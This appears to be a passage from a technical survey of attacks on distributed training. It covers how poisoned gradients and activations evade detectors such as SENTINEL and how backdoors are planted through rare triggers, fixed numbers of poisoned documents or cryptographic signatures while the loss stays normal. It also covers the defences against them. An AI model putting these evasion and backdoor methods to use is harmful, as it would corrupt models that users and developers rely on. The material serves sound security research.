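The settings that worked for the 0.6B model did not always work elsewhere. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 1.2B model on 64 workers with little further tuning. When attackers added noise to activation gradients, SENTINEL missed all of them, though it had caught every such attacker on the smaller model. The loss was 3.805, compared with 3.723 without an attack. When attackers sent old activations, SENTINEL caught them all, but only 37.5 percent of the workers it flagged were malicious. Attackers made up the same share of workers at each open stage, so flagging every worker there would have given the same result.

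One run trained a 4B model on 176 workers under a mixture of activation attacks. SENTINEL caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the loss ended at 3.714 compared with 3.668. The run covered only about one token for every eight parameters, so it is weak evidence about a fully trained model of that size.

The most realistic test used SWARM, a framework for training over the internet that sends each batch to whichever worker is available at the next stage. It ran on 128 cloud machines, with 32 coordinating nodes as verifiers and activations compressed by 96 percent. The run stopped after 2,500 steps to save money. SENTINEL flagged no honest workers. It caught 75 percent of the attackers when they altered only gradients, and 67 percent when some altered activations. The loss kept falling despite the uncaught attackers, whereas without SENTINEL the attackers disrupted training.

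Dolatabadi and colleagues say SENTINEL missed attackers because their attacks were too weak to matter. But in a separate test with the same compression and a fixed arrangement of workers, SENTINEL missed every attacker who added random noise to activations. That run had the highest loss of the thirteen, at 4.325, while the others were between 4.247 and 4.300.

In a fixed arrangement, a false activation stays in one pipeline until the workers average their parameter gradients. SWARM's routing, however, sends an undetected attacker batches from many coordinating nodes. The attacker can then distort all their EMAs, which might lead them to flag every honest worker at that stage. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

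### Repeating the work instead

Lu and colleagues showed in a 2023 preprint that pipelines are vulnerable to poisoning attacks. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues plant hidden behaviour instead, and they describe existing work on pipeline robustness as limited to poisoning attacks like those Lu and colleagues studied.

The 2023 experiments fine-tuned existing language models across six GPUs. Attackers either reversed the signs of an activation or replaced an activation gradient with random noise. When they did this in 70 percent of the steps, the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model trained on OpenWebText rose from 41 to more than 3,500 under either attack.

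At 30 percent, seven of the twelve attacked models had a lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had turned off dropout, a standard method of preventing it. The clean runs were therefore a poor baseline for comparison, and a good final loss did not mean the attack had left training unchanged.

Lu and colleagues' defence gives each worker a copy of the previous stage's layers, which it uses to repeat the previous worker's computation and compare the results. If the results differ, the system skips the suspect stages and continues. With attacks in half of the steps, the defended models again had a lower perplexity than the clean ones, perhaps because skipping layers also reduces overfitting. In the 2024 conference version, they claim that the check detects a poisoning attack with certainty in the step where it happens.

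Dolatabadi and colleagues compare SENTINEL with full duplication under mixed attacks on OpenWebText. They credit duplication with perfect detection at 6,483 tokens per second, and SENTINEL with 87 percent recall at 12,966. SENTINEL's speed is exactly twice duplication's, and they call the comparison conceptual, so the comparison is probably a calculation rather than a measurement.

Against mixed attacks, SENTINEL is the better choice because it trains twice as fast and the loss hardly changes. If every attacker instead changes 1 percent of the gradient signs, the damage could waste up to half of the training, which would cancel most of that advantage.

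A project may be able to use both SENTINEL and random rechecking. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random rechecking because some attacks ruin a run within a few steps, but SENTINEL catches attacks of that kind. The attacks it misses do their damage over many steps, so random checks have many chances to find them.

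## Does the attacked run end near the unattacked one?

SENTINEL compares the final losses of attacked and unattacked runs, but runs with similar losses can have parameters that are far apart. A short calculation shows when a small gradient error guarantees that the final parameters are close.

### Three bounds from one recursion

Take two runs with the same starting point and the same mini-batches in the same order. In one of them, an attacker adds an error $e_t$ of length at most $\zeta$ to each gradient. If $g_t(\theta)$ is the honest gradient at step $t$, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta'_t$ are the parameters of the baseline and the attacked run, then

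$$\theta'_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1} = \bigl[\theta'_t-\eta g_t(\theta'_t)\bigr]-\bigl[\theta_t-\eta g_t(\theta_t)\bigr]-\eta e_t$$

Each bracket is one honest step, taken from two different points. Suppose an honest step multiplies the distance between any two points by at most $\rho$. The distance $\Delta_t$ between the runs then satisfies

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\rho\,\Delta_t+\eta\zeta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\le\eta\zeta\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{T-1})$$

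The value of $\rho$ depends on the shape of the mini-batch losses.

- If they are strongly convex with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, and $\eta\le1/L$, an honest step pulls two points together and $\rho=1-\eta\mu$. The sum never exceeds $1/(\eta\mu)$, so $\Delta_T\le\zeta/\mu$.
- If they are only convex, an honest step doesn't push two points apart. Then $\rho=1$ and $\Delta_T\le\eta\zeta T$.
- If they are only $L$-smooth, two gradients differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. Then $\rho=1+\eta L$ and $\Delta_T\le\frac{\zeta}{L}\bigl((1+\eta L)^T-1\bigr)$.

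With $\eta L=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the last bound is about $21{,}000\,\zeta/L$. The next table uses $\eta=0.01$, $L=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.01$.

| Steps | Strongly convex | Convex | Smooth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.1 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | $1.6\times10^{41}$ |

Boudou and colleagues use this kind of recursion to compare two attacked runs whose data differ in one example. For strongly convex losses, their bound also stops growing with the number of steps.

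The exponential bound is exact for one unrealistic loss, $-Lx^2/2$, which keeps getting steeper away from its peak at zero. A baseline run that starts at the peak stays there, while the attacked run moves away faster and faster. In practice, other limits apply long before the distance becomes enormous. For example, if the system clips every gradient to a length of at most 1, neither run can travel farther than $\eta T$, so they can't end more than $2\eta T$ apart. For the 1,000-step run in the table, that limit is 20, while the exponential bound is 210. The exponential bound shows that smoothness alone doesn't keep two runs together, but not that real runs separate exponentially or that an attacker can choose where its run ends.

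When a loss has two minima, a small perturbation can send the run to a different one. Let $F(x)=(x^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at 1 and $-1$ and a local maximum at 0. Starting from $x=0.001$, the unattacked run converges to 1. If the attacker adds 0.002 to every gradient, the run converges to about $-1$ instead. Both final losses are nearly zero, but the runs end about two units apart.

If the attacker starts only after the run has reached 1, where the curvature is 2, the same error moves it by about $\zeta/\mu=0.001$. To push the run back over the hill, the attacker would need an error above 0.385, nearly 200 times as large. How far a small error moves a run therefore depends heavily on whether the run has already settled in a valley when the attack starts.

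### Changing one weight by one bit

Deep networks are extremely sensitive to small changes. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier twice on CIFAR-10 with identical settings, except that in one run they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from $-0.0066514308$ to $-0.0066514313$. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points.

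They then trained 100 models that differed only in which weight they changed by one bit, and compared the spread with that of 100 models whose seeds all differed.

| Task | Spread of accuracy, one bit changed | Spread, all seeds changed | Disagreement between two models, one bit changed (%) | Disagreement, all seeds changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet (20 models each) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
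| MNIST | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Penn Treebank (text) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 17.7 | 17.4 |

The spreads are standard deviations, in perplexity for the last row and percentage points of accuracy for the others. Except on MNIST, changing one bit had nearly as much effect as starting from entirely different weights. Two honest CIFAR-10 models with almost the same accuracy gave different answers for about one test image in ten.

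The loss of a linear model is convex, so a single small change never grows. As the convex bound predicts, Summers and Dinneen found no difference in any test prediction for linear models. With just one fully connected hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 points.

The timing of a change matters too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, made a copy, changed the copy slightly and then trained both on identical batches. To test whether the two final models lay in the same valley, they measured the loss along the straight line between them. If the loss rises above the value linearly interpolated between the losses at the two ends, a barrier separates them.

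For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier. After 0.5 percent of training, changes of the same size produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still produced any. Reordering the neurons to match the two models as closely as possible did not lower the barriers, so the models probably differed in more than neuron order.

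Two models can be connected by a low-loss path even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. In the two-weight model from the beginning, with loss $(ab-1)^2$, the points $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ give identical outputs. The loss is about 4.1 halfway along the straight line between them but stays at zero along the curve $ab=1$. Kwok and colleagues cite evidence that such curved low-loss paths connect most or even all minima of real networks. A barrier shows that averaging the two models' weights would give a bad model, but not that either model is worse than the other.

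They also found that the distance between two runs did not grow exponentially during training. A larger final distance usually went with a higher barrier in image models, but they found little or no such relationship in fine-tuned language models, so a project cannot infer much from the distance alone. Larger batches and a slower start to training made runs more stable, while Adam made them less stable.

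An attacker may not have to act in the first 0.5 percent of training. Kwok and colleagues changed the parameters only once, then trained both copies identically. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random choices differ for the rest. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the choices differed from the start. Their experiment is closer to the case of a stealthy attacker who acts at every step.

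An early ALIE attack on a deep network will almost certainly move the final parameters away from those of the unattacked run, because it changes the gradient by far more than one bit. Swapping two terms in a sum would almost certainly do the same. Honest runs don't end near each other either, so it isn't realistic to require an attacked run to end near the unattacked one.

### Faulty chips in real training runs

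Defective chips occasionally return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that this happened once every week or two during Gemini's training. It also cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3.

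Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They trained a language model with the Llama 3 8B architecture on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software made all healthy machines produce identical numbers, so any difference came from the faults.

Copying the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step isolated the gradient error at each step. The worst error on any machine was 5.1 percent of the gradient's length, and on twelve of the fifteen machines the error never exceeded 2 percent. If errors stay below 5.1 percent of the true gradient's length, the progress per step guaranteed by the descent bound for proportional errors falls by only 0.26 percent.

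When the machines trained without this correction, the losses on the faulty machines were nearly identical to those on the healthy one, but their parameters drifted steadily away from its parameters. Most drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its parameters then moved away quickly. This fits the one-bit experiments, since an error of almost any size starts the separation and training then widens it.

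Ma and colleagues conclude that the models were heading for different minima. That is plausible, but drift alone does not show it, because parameters can also move far along a flat valley. Their fine-tuning experiments give a better comparison because they include a healthy run with a different seed. The table shows how many answers differed from the original healthy run's when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions.

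| Question set | New seed on a healthy machine (%) | Faulty machines, largest change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 6.7 | 6.2, or 100 on one machine |
| MathQA | 56.8 | 42.2 |
| OpenbookQA | 18.7 | 17.2 |

On these tasks, the hardware faults usually changed the model no more than a new seed would have. The exception was one machine training on CosmosQA, where the loss jumped near the end of training and the model then answered no questions correctly. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered.

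In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during matrix multiplications to produce faults. Across the kinds of fault they surveyed, the parameters always ended up different from the baseline's, but most runs had a normal loss. Runs whose parameters were farther from the baseline's did not always have a higher loss.

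They then chose two sensitive operations in the backward pass and disturbed them about once every 100 steps, for one to five steps at a time. These were the losses after 10,000 steps.

| Parameters | No faults | With faults | Standard deviation between fault-free seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 0.002 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 0.001 |

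These increases are well outside the variation between seeds and about as large as those from the milder attacks that SENTINEL missed. Altenbernd and colleagues estimate that the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. When they checked for sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates and repeated the suspect steps, the loss returned to the fault-free value. A stealthy attacker would avoid causing such jumps.

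A fault's immediate effect on the loss is a poor guide to its lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with two language models of about 130 million parameters, corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time in the output of one component at 1 percent of the training steps. Among faults in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, changed the loss only modestly at first but produced the largest differences in the final loss. Faults in several other components caused much larger jumps in the loss that later faded.

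Xia and colleagues used a strict standard of comparison, since their repeated clean runs ended within 0.0005 of each other. In the experiments above, runs with different seeds differed by more than that, so some of the lasting differences may be smaller than the effect of changing the seed.

These studies of hardware faults measure how training responds to small accidental errors. They can't establish that deliberate errors of the same size would be equally harmless, because an attacker can push in the same direction at every step.

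### Comparing distributions of models

Two honest runs can end far apart, so it makes more sense to compare the distributions of final models across many seeds than to compare individual runs. In the two-valley example, suppose the starting point follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the honest runs end in each valley. An attacker who adds 0.002 to every gradient moves the dividing point from 0 to 0.002, so 50.08 percent of runs end on the left. The distribution barely changes, even though a run that starts between the two dividing points ends two units from its baseline.

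The server computes the final model by a fixed calculation from the starting parameters, the record of all messages, and any random choices it makes. Anyone with a test that tells attacked models from honest ones could apply it to a record of messages by first computing the model from the record. So if no test on the full record can tell attacked runs from honest ones, no test on the final models can either. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds however chaotic training is.

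The total variation distance measures how well the best possible test can do. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The earlier calculation with a shift of $\delta$ in one coordinate of one worker's messages limits it to $\delta\sqrt T/(2\sigma)$. For $\delta=0.001\sigma$ and $T=10{,}000$,

$$\frac{0.001\times100}{2}=0.05$$

In the mail filter example, half of honest runs relied on the red flag. With this attacker, the share would be between 45 and 55 percent, however the messages relate to the filter. For $\delta=0.3\sigma$, the same formula gives a bound of 15, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

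With normally distributed noise, the exact limit on rare outcomes is much tighter than a total variation of 0.05 implies. If 1 percent of honest runs produce a certain kind of model, at most 1.3 percent of attacked runs do, and 0.1 percent can rise only to 0.14 percent. The total variation alone would allow a kind of model that almost no honest run produces to appear in one attacked run out of twenty.

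The bound weakens quickly as the attacker changes more coordinates. If it shifts each of a million coordinates by $0.001\sigma$, the total shift has length $\sigma$, and the formula gives 50. To keep the bound at 0.05, the attacker would have to limit the total length to $0.001\sigma$, or a millionth of $\sigma$ per coordinate. The bound also weakens with more attackers. If twelve workers each shift one coordinate by $0.001\sigma$, the bound on their combined record is 0.17.

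The final models can be similar even when the bound is large, because training may erase the difference between the records. On a loss with a single steep valley, every run ends near the bottom even if the attack is obvious in the messages.

The condition covers every possible test on the whole record, so the absence of a SENTINEL alarm is not enough for this argument to guarantee anything about a pipeline.

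### Adding noise on purpose

A project doesn't know the exact distribution of honest mini-batch noise, but it can add noise of its own. Suppose the server shortens every worker's vector to a length of at most 1 and averages 50 of them. One attacker can then change the average by at most $2/50=0.04$, since both its honest message and its false one have length at most 1. If the server adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to each coordinate at every step, the total variation after 10,000 steps is at most

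$$\frac{0.04\times100}{2s}=\frac{2}{s}$$

To get 0.05, $s$ has to be 40. The guarantee holds without a detector, whatever the attacker sends. It resembles differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one participant's data can change the distribution of a published result.

The method adds too much noise for a large model with few workers. Over the run, the noise in one coordinate adds up to about $40\times100=4{,}000$. For a million coordinates, the accumulated noise has length 4 million, while the gradients can add up to a length of at most 10,000. With 50,000 workers instead of 50, the server would need only a thousandth of the noise, and the accumulated length would fall to 4,000. The method therefore suits training in which each participant has very little influence, such as training across many phones. Twelve attackers would require twelve times as much noise as one. The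 guarantee also compares the attacked run with a baseline run that has the same added noise, and that baseline may itself produce a poor model.

*CRFL* (2021) protects individual predictions against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through its own training data. During training, the server clips the model's parameter vector to a maximum length and adds noise to it. At test time, it makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote. Suppose 80 percent of the copies would answer "cat" without an attack. If the attack can change that share by at most 5 points, at least 75 percent still answer "cat", so the prediction stays the same.

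CRFL guarantees the same behaviour, but only for a particular input and a limited attack. It calculates a radius for each input, and its answer stays the same as long as the changes to the training data are smaller than that radius. The guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary false messages. The CRFL paper tested the method on three datasets. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) also tested it and found, as expected, that more noise allowed CRFL to certify larger changes but clearly reduced accuracy.

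### Calculating every model an attacker could reach

Another approach keeps the seed fixed and adds no noise. At each step, it calculates a set that contains every parameter vector an allowed attack could have produced. If all the models in the final set give the same answer for an input, no allowed attack could have changed that answer.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does this for SGD, Adam and similar methods without changing the training procedure. The attacker may alter a limited number of training examples and labels in any way and may adapt its choices during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a single framework for certifying differential privacy, unlearning (removing the influence of particular training examples) and resistance to poisoned data.

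These certificates cover only poisoned data, so they don't apply to a Byzantine worker that sends an arbitrary vector. The same kind of calculation would work for any gradient error with a known bound, but the resulting set can become far larger than the set of models an attacker could reach.

With the loss $x^2/2$, a step size of 0.1 and a gradient error of at most 0.1, the strongly convex bound shows that no attack starting from 0 can move the parameter farther than 0.1. The simplest set calculation stores only a lower and an upper limit for $x$. If $x$ lies within $r$ of zero, the false gradient lies within $r+0.1$ of zero. To find the new upper limit, the calculation combines the largest $x$ with the most negative gradient, which gives $r+0.1(r+0.1)=1.1r+0.01$. These two values can't occur together, because a large positive $x$ has a large positive gradient, which pulls it back toward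 zero.

After 100 steps, this calculation allows the parameter to be anywhere between about $-1{,}378$ and $1{,}378$. It again gives exponential growth that real training runs did not show, this time because it does not account for how the gradient depends on the parameter. A useful certificate for a long run has to track that dependence, which is much harder for a model with millions of parameters.

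## Can hidden behaviour be planted while the loss stays normal?

A certificate for a single input is useful because the average loss reveals so little about what a model does on rare inputs. An attacker can exploit this with a backdoor that changes the model's answer whenever an input contains some unusual feature, the trigger. If a share $q$ of all inputs contain the trigger, the average loss splits into two parts:

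$$F(\theta) = (1-q)\,F_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + q\,F_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

Suppose the backdoor raises the loss on trigger inputs by $c$ and doesn't change the loss on other inputs. If a fraction $q$ of inputs contain the trigger, the average loss rises by only $qc$. For a trigger in one input in a million, like the rare phrase at the beginning, that is a millionth of $c$. The change is just as hard to detect in the gradient. At the same frequency, a gradient of length 100 on the trigger inputs contributes a vector of length only 0.0001 to the average gradient.

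### A weight that almost no input uses

Suppose a model has a weight $u$ that matters only when the trigger is present, which happens in one input in a million. On those inputs the model outputs $u$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Honest training has reached $u=1$, and an attacker wants $u=-1$. At $-1$ the loss on trigger inputs is 2, but the increase in average loss and the length of the gradient are both only 0.000002, so the model is almost perfectly trained by the standard of a convergence theorem.

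With a step size of 0.1, a steady gradient error of 0.002 moves $u$ from 1 to $-1$ in about 10,000 steps. The honest gradient opposes this error but is at most a thousandth of its size. If the attacker then stops, each further step closes a ten-millionth of the remaining gap, so honest training needs about ten million steps to undo 63 percent of the change. In the earlier quadratic example, an attacker could move the parameters furthest along flat directions, and features that appear in almost no inputs produce very flat directions.

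Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the change, because a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 1 percent chance of containing the trigger. If the attacker picks a trigger that never occurs by accident, such as a nonsense word, the average loss need not change.

### Backdoors within the honest spread

Baruch and colleagues used ALIE to plant backdoors in 2019. Twelve of 51 workers pulled the model towards a backdoored version of itself, keeping every coordinate of their updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. These shifts were below the vote-count limit, unlike those in their attacks on convergence.

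The trigger was a small bright square in the corner of an image, and the attackers wanted the model to put every image with the square into one class. The table gives the model's accuracy on clean images and the share of images with the square that it put into that class.

| Aggregation rule | Clean, MNIST (%) | Clean, CIFAR-10 (%) | Square, MNIST (%) | Square, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
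| Plain averaging, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Plain averaging | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost perfectly under all three robust rules and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points, which the people running the training would notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. Baruch and colleagues argue that they wouldn't know this for a new task. Part of the drop may also come from the robust rules, since the unattacked run used plain averaging.

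Plain averaging again diluted the shift and resisted the attack best. But it failed against a stronger attack on MNIST with a shift of 1, where the model classified 95.6 percent of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen output every time the trigger was present.

In a second experiment, the attackers tried to make the model mislabel one particular training image. It did so more than 95 percent of the time, and the attack lowered accuracy by under 1 point on MNIST and 1 to 5 points on CIFAR-10. In the NeurIPS version, Baruch and colleagues report that backdoors also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, the hardest of their three datasets. A small network that already performs poorly on its main task probably has little capacity left to learn a hidden one.

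### Do limits on the size of updates stop backdoors?

In federated learning, phones or institutions train a shared model on their private data and send their changes to a server, which averages them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced an attack in which one participant enlarges its update until the averaged model nearly equals the attacker's own. A server can respond by clipping large updates and adding a little noise, but in the paper's experiments, settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

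Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used EMNIST, with handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and sampled 30 participants per round. The attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest updates mostly had a length below 2. When the server limited update length to 3, the attacker could shift the average by only about 0.1 per round, and the attack failed with almost no loss of performance on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself but helped when the server also added noise. The backdoor also became less effective when attackers made up less than 1 percent of participants.

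Sun and colleagues described clipping as a possible defence against the attacks known at the time, but warned that an attacker might find a better update within the clipping limit.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with backdoors triggered by rare inputs. On EMNIST, they too trained the model to label 7s as 1s, but their 7s came from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, which no honest participant held. In other tasks, the model learned to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, or praise of the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

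Attackers who kept their updates within the length limit and took part in one round in ten got past clipping, weak noise, Krum and its averaging variant, and the geometric median. In some runs Krum helped the attacker by discarding honest updates and keeping the attacker's. Attackers who only poisoned their data, and then trained honestly on it, got past clipping and the geometric median, but both versions of Krum stopped them on CIFAR-10.

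The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, and training on those examples counteracts the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the rare images with correct labels, their attack weakened on all five tasks, though it remained fairly strong when the attacker held half of those images. In the model with weight $u$, giving honest workers more trigger examples raises $q$, which strengthens the honest pull and makes the backdoor more visible in the loss.

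Later tests fit this explanation. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment, and clipping with weak noise cut the backdoor's success rate to 16 percent with little effect on the main task. On Reddit comments, however, clipping left three backdoors with success rates of 60 to 70 percent, and adding noise lowered two of them only to 57 and 55 percent.

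*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) used rare words as triggers in text models. These models store a separate vector of parameters for each word, and the attack changed only the rare words' vectors, which are much like the weight $u$. With the tightest clipping that did not hurt the main task, the backdoor was almost as effective at the end of training as it was without clipping. With enough noise to interfere noticeably with the main task, the backdoor still worked about 75 percent of the time.

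Stricter filtering also harms honest participants with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave one honest participant 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected that participant's updates along with the attacker's, and the final model recognised those planes poorly. With heavy noise, accuracy fell more on Southwest planes than on ordinary planes.

Clipping is worth using because it prevents a takeover in a single round, but no setting in these experiments reliably stopped rare-input backdoors without hurting the main task. However, the attacks may be less practical than their papers suggest. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that tests attacks and defences under the same conditions, found that popular examples of both performed worse than earlier papers had claimed. Malicious participants often needed so much computing time that a server deadline could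 exclude them, and several defences severely reduced accuracy or slowed aggregation.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Earlier research on poisoning language models usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same. Since the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, it needed a share of poisoned text roughly 43 times smaller. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

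One possible reason is that only examples containing the trigger move the weight $u$. If the step size and batch size stay the same, the effect therefore depends on how many such examples the model sees and hardly at all on the amount of clean text. Robust aggregation theory measures attackers by their fraction $\gamma$, and its bounds on the gradient error shrink as $\gamma$ does. Those bounds can be correct and still offer no protection against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents.

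Peinemann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a single poisoned example, without knowing all the other data. The proof covers linear regression, linear classification and two-layer networks.

Souly and colleagues studied attackers who only supply text. A Byzantine worker that chooses its own training text could mount the same attack, and recomputing its work would not reveal it. The pipeline attack by Ersoy and colleagues shows that workers who hold only part of a model can also plant hidden behaviour. The final losses in SENTINEL's experiments are therefore weak evidence that the attackers it missed left no backdoor.

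### Why inspecting the model may not help

A project could try to examine the finished model instead. Wang and colleagues give three theoretical reasons for pessimism, of varying strength.

The first connects backdoors with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a finished model. Suppose a change of length at most $\varepsilon$ to each of $k$ inputs would fool the model. Under certain assumptions, the attacker can change the weights of one layer instead, by at most

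$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

so that the model misjudges the original inputs and answers as before on the clean data. Here $\rho$ measures how far the layer's activations for different examples are from being linearly dependent. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $k=25$ and $\rho=2$, a change of 0.25 is enough. But the proof needs the activations of all the examples, clean ones included, to be linearly independent. A layer with 4,096 units can satisfy this for at most 4,096 examples, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

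Their second result is that checking whether a network matches a given correct function on every input is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. This applies to the worst case, so the networks attackers actually produce might still be easy to check.

The third is a network that differs from the correct function only in a tiny region, which random or gradient-based search would almost surely miss. In the published proof sketch, the network differs where the average of the input's coordinates is at least 1/2, but that region contains half of all inputs if they are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Raising the cutoff to 3/4 repairs the argument. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the region then contains less than one input in $10^{166}$.

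Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a much stronger result using cryptography. A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Forging a signature without the secret key is believed to be infeasible. An attacker can build this signature check into a model, so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and otherwise answers as the original model would.

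Finding any input on which the two models differ would then require forging a signature. If a random string is valid with probability $2^{-128}$, someone who tries $10^{18}$ inputs has about a $3\times10^{-21}$ chance of finding one. This protects the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model, but someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for some learning methods, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with the weights and all the training data. These methods compute a large set of random features of the input and train only the layer on top. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. A referee who repeated the training with those numbers would get exactly the same model. A project can guard against this particular attack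 by drawing its random numbers publicly, so that no participant controls them.

These theorems concern an attacker who trains the whole model or at least controls its randomness. They don't show that a stealthy worker, limited to small errors in some of the gradients, could produce a cryptographic backdoor.

### Three strengths of "undetected"

Baruch and colleagues wrote that their attack would go unnoticed whichever defence the server chose. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that this held only for the defences in the paper. An absence of alarms is evidence only against attacks that the server's tests would detect.

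| The attack passes | What follows | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One detector's threshold | That detector's statistic is in its normal range | Anything the statistic ignores, possibly including the loss |
| Every efficient test of the final model | Loss and accuracy on ordinary test sets are nearly the same | Behaviour on inputs that only the attacker can find |
| Every statistical test, however slow | Honest runs produce each kind of model about as often | The outcome of a particular run |

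The guarantee in the second row implies a similar loss, because measuring the loss on a test set is an efficient test and a clear difference would expose the attack. It doesn't imply a similar distribution over final models. Every attacked model contains a signature backdoor and practically no honest model does, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1. Someone with unlimited time could tell the two kinds of model apart by trying every possible signature.

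Only the condition in the third row, which the data-processing argument needs, rules this out. Even then, an attacker may know an input that the model gets wrong, because honestly trained models also have adversarial examples and anyone can search for them after training. The guarantee is only that the attack has not made such failures more common.

ALIE's backdoors belong in the first row, because a detector that kept totals could expose a steady shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

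### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers modulo some large number, and the correct function is linear, so that $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. A model $h$ agrees with $f$ except on one input in a million, which the attacker chose. Instead of asking for $h(x)$, the user draws a random $r$ and computes

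$$h(x+r)-h(r)$$

$x+r$ and $r$ are each uniformly random, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a bad input. The answer is therefore wrong at most twice in a million attempts for every $x$, including the trigger, though the user never learns whether the model had a backdoor. The method depends on an algebraic rule that links the correct answers, and no such rule links the correct label for one photograph to the labels of random other photographs.

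A user can add a little random noise to each image before the model receives it. This would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values and would rarely change what the picture shows. The noise would not remove a trigger like the Southwest livery, which would still be visible.

Other defences intervene during training. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* presents shadow learning, which provably prevents backdoors in a simplified setting when combined with a filter that uses robust covariance estimates. On EMNIST, it reduced the attack success rate by 95 to 99 percent with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

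Further training on trusted data is simpler, but its effect depends on what the data contains. Wang and colleagues believe that honest examples of the targeted inputs erase the backdoor. A project that doesn't know the trigger can't collect such examples on purpose, and in the model with the weight $u$, training on clean data without the trigger would never correct $u$.
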